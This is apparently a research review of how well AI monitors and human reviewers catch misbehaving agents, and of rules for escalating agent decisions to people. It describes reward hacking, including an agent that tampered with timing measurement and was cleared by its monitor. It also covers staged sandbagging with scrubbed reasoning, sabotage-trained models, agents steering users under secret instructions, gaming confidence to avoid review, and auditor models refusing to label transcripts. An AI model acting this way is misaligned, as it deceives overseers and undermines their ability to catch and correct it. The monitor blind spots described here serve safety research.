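METR found 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking. It found no natural examples of the most severe kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove references to those instructions from Claude's reasoning. People also reviewed 1,014 harmless transcripts for comparison. A monitor then read each transcript in sections and scored it for misconduct from 0 to 10.

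The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts. METR chose 5% because it estimated its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. If the monitors read all 103 examples of reward hacking, the 87% figure has a margin of error of six or seven points.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with two of METR's original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The improvement on reward hacking cannot be credited to newer models alone, because the rerun also included GPT-5, the best monitor in the original test. The two tests may also have used different transcripts, since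 METR released only 7,179 publicly.

A year of progress in AI made little difference on sandbagging. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. They suspect a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results could be compared. A designer therefore can't assume that the most capable model available will do the audit.

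These results may be too optimistic. METR warns that its staged examples of sandbagging are often obvious, while a real case could look just like the work of a weaker model. Monitors sometimes missed even obvious misconduct. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program interfered with the measurement of its running time instead. The monitor gave it a score of 0 and reported that it had not cheated.

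Anthropic also tested auditing on a task with a known answer. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human and an auditing agent work together to examine five models. The pair identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did, and with only three cases, the true catch rate could still be below 40%.

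The tests provide little evidence about whether auditors side with the agents whose transcripts they read. METR told some monitors which model had produced a transcript, and this made no difference to how well they detected sandbagging. But all the staged sandbagging came from a Claude model, so the result for GPT-5 can't show whether it would protect another OpenAI model. The Claude monitors did rather poorly, which METR attributes to a prompt that may not have suited them. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model faithfully audits others from the same company.

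If auditors adopt an agent's viewpoint because they read its reasoning, a designer could show them only its actions, as Anthropic does for the monitor in Claude Code. When METR hid the reasoning, auditors detected reward hacking about as often, though few transcripts were available for that comparison. They detected less sandbagging, where the only sign of misconduct may be in the reasoning. A designer could also have one auditor read the full transcript and another only the actions, then send their disagreements to a person, but neither study tested this.

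### False alarms at scale

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but most agents behave properly most of the time, so it applies to a very large number of harmless transcripts. Suppose an auditor reads a million transcripts, of which 1% are bad. If it catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, then

true alarms = 10,000 × 0.80 = 8,000

false alarms = 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500

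Only about one alarm in seven is real, and the auditor misses 2,000 bad transcripts. If a person needed just five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The proportion of real alarms depends heavily on how common misconduct is:

| Share of the million transcripts that are bad | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
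|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |

A better catch rate does little to solve this. Even if the auditor caught all 10,000 bad transcripts in the middle row, only 17% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at a catch rate of 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. Raising the score needed to trigger an alarm would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower the catch rate. METR's monitors rarely gave scores between the two ends of the scale, which made fine adjustments difficult.

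Requiring a second auditor to confirm each alarm would also reduce false alarms, provided the two made different mistakes. The review that cited the board's approval is a reason not to assume they would.

False alarms are a smaller problem when investigators know that something went wrong. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 700 of the 1,300 transcripts came from agents that had joined the attack. At the same error rates, an auditor looking for attackers would flag 560 of those transcripts and about 30 of the others, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. False alarms become a larger problem again when the same investigators look for something rare, which may be why so many of the ten reports of agents considering alerting humans were wrong.

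Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. The arithmetic supports the second conclusion, since 2,000 bad transcripts go unnoticed in the example. The first one needs a qualification. One can estimate the share of bad transcripts from the share flagged with

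estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of all transcripts, and the formula correctly gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 1%. If the false-alarm rate on these transcripts is really 6% but the designer still assumes 5%, the auditor flags 6.74% and the estimate more than doubles to 2.3%. If the real rate is 4%, the estimate falls below zero. When misconduct is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can therefore affect the estimate more than the misconduct does.

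A better method is to have people check a random sample of the alarms. In a sample of 500, they would find about 70 real ones, which puts the total number of real alarms at 8,000, give or take about 1,700. Dividing by the 80% catch rate gives an estimate of 10,000 bad transcripts. This estimate still depends on the catch rate, but no longer on the assumed false-alarm rate. If people instead read 500 transcripts chosen at random from the whole million, they would expect to find only five bad ones, too few for a precise estimate.

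The same auditor is also good enough to decide which transcripts people should read first. It narrows a million transcripts to 57,500 that contain 80% of the misconduct, so about one in seven of the transcripts people read would show misconduct, instead of one in a hundred. It is not good enough to trigger penalties automatically, because six in seven of the flagged agents would have done nothing wrong. It also can't clear an agent when one missed case could be disastrous, because about one in 470 unflagged transcripts would still show misconduct, and these may include transcripts from the agents that were most careful to look harmless.

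## When should the agents stop and ask a human?

People can't read every alarm an auditor raises or every answer a panel approves, so a system needs a rule for choosing which cases to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive one from two costs, that of a mistake and that of a human's time. An agent should escalate when

(1 − probability that the agent is right) × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

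An agent should escalate when the expected loss from acting is greater than the cost of a review. This happens when its probability of being right is below 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a mistake). Suppose an agent approves refunds. A wrong decision costs 40 euros, and a review takes ten minutes of an employee's time, worth 5 euros. The threshold is 1 − 5/40, or 87.5%. If the agent is 95% likely to be right, the expected loss is 2 euros and it should act. If it is 80% likely to be right, the expected loss is 8 euros and it should escalate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar rule to content moderation and calculates the cost of a review as the moderator's time multiplied by the hourly wage.

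The rule can send the reviewer more cases than there is time to review. In the next example, every case is worth reviewing at 50 cents a minute, but reviewing them all would take 140 minutes and the reviewer has only 60.

| Type of case | Cases waiting | Chance the agent is wrong | Cost of a mistake | Minutes per review | Expected saving per review | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
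| Address change | 10 | 5% | €100 | 2 | €5 | €2.50 |
| Refund | 6 | 30% | €40 | 10 | €12 | €1.20 |
| Contract | 1 | 10% | €600 | 60 | €60 | €1.00 |

If the reviewer starts with the cases most likely to be wrong, the hour goes on refunds and saves 72 euros. Reviewing the contract instead saves 60 euros. The best use of the hour is to review all the address changes and four refunds, which saves 98 euros. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends ranking cases by the value of reviewing them, and adds that a review is worth little if the reviewer can't correct the mistake. In the paper's own test, with time to review a fifth of the cases, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one of two measures.

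Models don't reliably apply such a rule on their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in such cases, and asked whether to act or escalate. With no information about costs, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. Either threshold could be right, depending on the costs, but a designer who swaps one model for the other could greatly change the human's workload.

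GPT-5-mini chose correctly whether to escalate 87% of the time, up from 65%, when the prompt stated that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating and the model had more room to reason. A small Qwen model trained on the calculation was almost never wrong when the prompt gave the accuracy figure, but was right only about 84% of the time without it. A program can do the arithmetic, but it is hard to estimate how likely the agent is to be right.

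### Agreement before and after discussion

A system with several agents could use their agreement as that estimate and skip the review when they are unanimous. Kohli's judges were right more often when unanimous, but they had never seen one another's answers. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested how consulting first affects this signal.

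Three copies of a model took on specialist medical roles, analysed a question separately and voted. The model then summarised their analyses in a short report. Each agent read the report and voted again, and a last call to the model produced the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues ran this procedure with three models on 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions. The results for the US questions were:

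| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous before consultation | 81.2% | 90.3% | 55.8% |
| Unanimous after consultation | 96.8% | 96.1% | 83.7% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers, before | 89.9% | 94.0% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers, after | 84.5% | 92.0% | 70.9% |
| AUROC of agreement, before | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| AUROC of agreement, after | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

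The AUROC here measures how well agreement separates right final answers from wrong ones. After consultation it was close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Accuracy after consultation was within a point of the accuracy of a simple majority of the first votes.

The signal weakened because dissenters gave in whether or not they were right. Across both sets of questions, lone dissenters switched to the majority's answer in 59 to 72% of cases when they were right and the majority was wrong, and in 63 to 78% of cases when their own answer was wrong. A unanimous final vote therefore doesn't show whether the agents agreed from the start. On the US questions, answers that were unanimous after consultation were right 81 to 94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58 to 63% of the time if they had first split two to one.

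Agreement after a discussion could still be informative if agents changed their minds for good reasons. In a simulation where only mistaken dissenters switched, the AUROC stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 on the US questions. Even with a team of three different models, though, the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.57 on the Vietnamese questions.

A designer should therefore record each agent's answer before it sees anyone else's, and base escalation on those first answers. Suppose a human takes the 200 questions with the least agreement out of 1,000. At the error rates for Qwen3-32B on the US exam, about 82 of the other 800 answers would be wrong if the designer measured agreement on the first answers, and 124 if on the later ones. Escalating 200 questions at random would leave about 134 wrong. Saving the first answers takes almost no extra work, since the agents already produce them. Skipping the consultation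 when the first answers were unanimous kept accuracy within 0.4 points and cut the number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7.

Longer debates make the final vote even less useful. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94 to 99% of the groups that began divided were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% when agents reflected instead of debating. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round. Replacing one vote with a verifier's vote corrected some errors when done before the debate, but none when done afterwards. A system that calls a verifier or a human only when agents disagree should therefore check for disagreement before the debate begins.

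### When every agent agrees at once

If all the agents make the same mistake immediately, their first votes give no warning. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, looked for warning signs in how the agreement formed and what supported it. Their medical system takes eight answers from one model. If the answers differ, it retrieves documents and asks again, for up to eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B, all eight first answers matched on 746 US exam questions and were wrong on 100 of them. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the immediately unanimous answers were wrong.

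Answers were less reliable when the agents took longer to agree, with the error rate rising from 13.4% for immediate agreement to 58.2% for agreement in the fourth round. A score based on the whole history had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.512 for agreement at the end. This comparison overstates the value of the history because the system stops once its answers match, which makes final agreement the same for every question that reached unanimity. Agreement in the first round alone had an AUROC of 0.677, so saving the first votes is enough to get most of the improvement.

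When the answers are unanimous from the start, there is no history to examine, so Wang, Wang and Yang used two other tests. One measures whether the conclusions of the eight explanations support one another. The other retrieves documents that favour a different answer and asks the model again. Across three sets of questions, the second test overturned 14 to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers and only 3 to 6% of the right ones, but it left 73 to 86% of the wrong answers in place.

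Together the two tests had an AUROC of 0.685 on the US questions. Wang, Wang and Yang used them to choose which unanimous answers to release, with a permitted error rate of 15%. The system released 55% of them, and 9.0% of those were wrong. Releasing every unanimous answer would also have met the 15% limit, since only 13.4% were wrong. With a 10% limit and more calibration data, the system released only 22%.

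### A threshold for one judge

Confidence and agreement only rank the cases. Somebody still has to choose a cut-off, and one that worked on a few hundred past cases may have been lucky. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose it in a way that allows for luck. Their judges compare two texts, such as two summaries, and try to pick the one most people would prefer. The procedure has four steps:

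1. Estimate the judge's confidence by asking it several times, each time with examples of a different person's past choices, and averaging the probabilities it gives. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error, because GPT-4 was overconfident when asked directly.
2. Collect about 500 comparisons that people have already judged.
3. Start with a very high confidence threshold. Count how often the judge disagreed with people above it, and calculate a cautious upper estimate of the true rate. Keep lowering the threshold until the upper estimate exceeds the permitted rate, and use the last threshold that passed.
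4. On a new case, accept the verdict if the judge's confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise pass the case to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, give no verdict.

"Escalate" in the paper's title means moving to a stronger model, but a designer can send the cases still unresolved at the end to a human.

Suppose the permitted rate of disagreement is 10%. At one threshold, the judge decides 200 of the labelled cases and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper estimate of the disagreement rate, at 90% confidence, is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge decides 250 cases and disagrees with people on 22, or 8.8%. That is still under the limit, but the upper estimate is about 11.6%, so this threshold fails and the search stops.

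The guarantee is that, on average, at least 90% of the system's verdicts on the cases it decides agree with most people. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, here also 90%, because the labelled sample can be unrepresentative. On summaries, the system decided 55.7% of cases and met its 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers skipped the upper estimate and picked GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate, they met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

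### A set of answers from several agents

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, instead turn the opinions of several agents into a list of answers that remain plausible. Three models debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds and state a probability for every option. The next steps use conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate:

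1. Average the agents' probabilities for each option.
2. For each of a set of questions with known answers, calculate 1 minus the average probability of the right answer. A high score means that the agents found the right answer implausible.
3. Sort these scores and take the cut-off that covers the chosen share. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, it is the 90th lowest score.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose own score is no higher than the cut-off. If one option remains, the agents act on it. If several remain, a human receives the shortlist. If none does, a human reviews the whole question.

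If the cut-off is 0.7, an option needs an average probability of at least 30% to stay. Suppose the agents give option A an average of 60% and option B 32%. Both stay, so a human decides. If A had 85%, no other option could reach 30%, so the agents would act on A.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer for at least the chosen share of new questions, on average, even if the agents' probabilities are badly calibrated. But the guarantee covers all the sets together, and agents act only on the sets with one option. Suppose the target is 95%, and 1,000 questions produce 200 single answers and 800 longer lists. If all 50 permitted misses fall among the single answers, only 75% of those are right. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't hold if the system ends each debate as soon as one option remains.

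In the tests, with a 95% target, 586 of 4,158 questions ended in a unanimous wrong answer. The final set had more than one option for 82% of these, so a human would have seen about 480 of them. The human would also have seen 32% of the 3,434 unanimous right answers, or about 1,100 more cases. A simpler rule, which escalates whenever the top option's average probability is below 95%, would have sent the human 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. The elaborate method was therefore hardly better at finding mistakes. It does add the guarantee and the shortlist, though on law questions the shortlist averaged 6.9 of the ten options.

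### What breaks the guarantees

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose a system handles 900 routine questions with 98% success and 100 rare ones with 68%, which averages 95%. This meets a 95% guarantee even though the system fails on 32% of the rare questions. If rare questions later become half of the total, the average falls to 83%. Jung and colleagues calibrated on texts from some models and judged texts from others, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. That is a milder change than moving from routine questions to expert ones. Replacing a model or rewriting a prompt can also make the old threshold invalid, so the designer should calibrate again after either change.

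Mistakes that every agent shares don't invalidate the guarantees, provided the calibration cases contain them in the same proportion as new cases, because they count as errors during calibration and make the threshold stricter. But neither method can detect a particular shared mistake, since a confident wrong answer looks the same as a confident right one. The methods can only treat every question more cautiously. On law questions, an option needed an average probability of only 0.3% to stay in the set, so the system escalated nearly every question. In mathematics, the agents were usually right, so the threshold was lenient and the sets flagged only 11% of the 35 unanimous wrong answers.

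If the people who labelled the calibration cases made the same mistake as the agents, the methods would count that mistake as correct. The guarantees would also fail if an agent changed its stated confidence to avoid review, because the calibration cases describe how it behaved before the change.

### When the human knows less

The escalation rule assumes that the human always gets the right answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could assume this because their agents had to predict people's own decisions. The assumption suits a question about what a user wants, but not one about whether a proof is valid. If the reviewer can be wrong too, an agent should escalate when

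(reviewer's probability of being right − agent's probability of being right) × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

Deciding whether to escalate involves the same comparison as learning to defer, between the agents' accuracy and the human's, but also takes the human's time into account. If the agents are right 80% of the time on some kind of question and the reviewer 75%, escalating those questions leads to more errors, even if the reviewer's time is ignored. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, accepts this reasoning for matters such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out, so one can measure both and use whichever predicts better. A person may still have to approve some actions because only that person has the authority to.

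Seeing the agents' answer can also make reviewers perform worse. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. The physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent had secret instructions to favour. Measuring how much the agent swayed them would require knowing how often people choose the same option without it.

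Even expert reviewers may do worse with automated help. The Transmitter describes a test with 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that a senior reviewer is immune to this problem.

### Approval out of habit

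Reviewers may also become less attentive as they review more cases. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Over time, their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot's code and 3.8 for Devin's, while they put less effort into comments. The paper attributes this mainly to habit. Better code would also justify more approvals and fewer comments, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the change was a mistake.

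Turan simulated how reviewer fatigue would affect an escalation policy. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 cases, then reliability falls by 2 percentage points per case to a minimum of 20%. Escalating all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating only 64% of the actions let 42% through. This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has measured in people who review agents. Still, it shows why a designer shouldn't assume that escalating more actions has no downside.

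Monitors at AI companies already flag far more transcripts than people can read. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, after AI has filtered and summarised the rest.

Evidence is mixed on whether a better display of the agents' work helps people check it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a computer-using agent missed small but important errors in a long list of its steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people checked AI output more carefully when checking took less effort or a mistake seemed to have worse consequences. It also warns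 that nearly all such evidence predates agents that work for long periods.

Reviewers could also record their judgement before seeing the agents' verdict, just as each agent should before seeing the others' verdicts. This takes longer, so it may suit only the most important cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how many cases each reviewer handles and pausing low-priority agents when the queue grows too long.

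A record of approvals can't show whether any of this works because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, careful and careless approvals look the same in it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* and Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting cases with known faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. The designer should also plant sound cases to detect a reviewer who rejects everything.

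The designer can use these results in the escalation rule. In the refund example, the agent has a 20% chance of making a 40-euro mistake, so the expected loss is 8 euros. A 5-euro review would be worth it if the reviewer caught every mistake, but a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%, saves only 4.80 euros per case, even before counting good refunds wrongly refused. Twenty faults give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the designer should plant more before deciding to drop the review. If a mistake cost 4,000 euros, the same reviewer would save 480 euros per case but still miss 40% of the mistakes.
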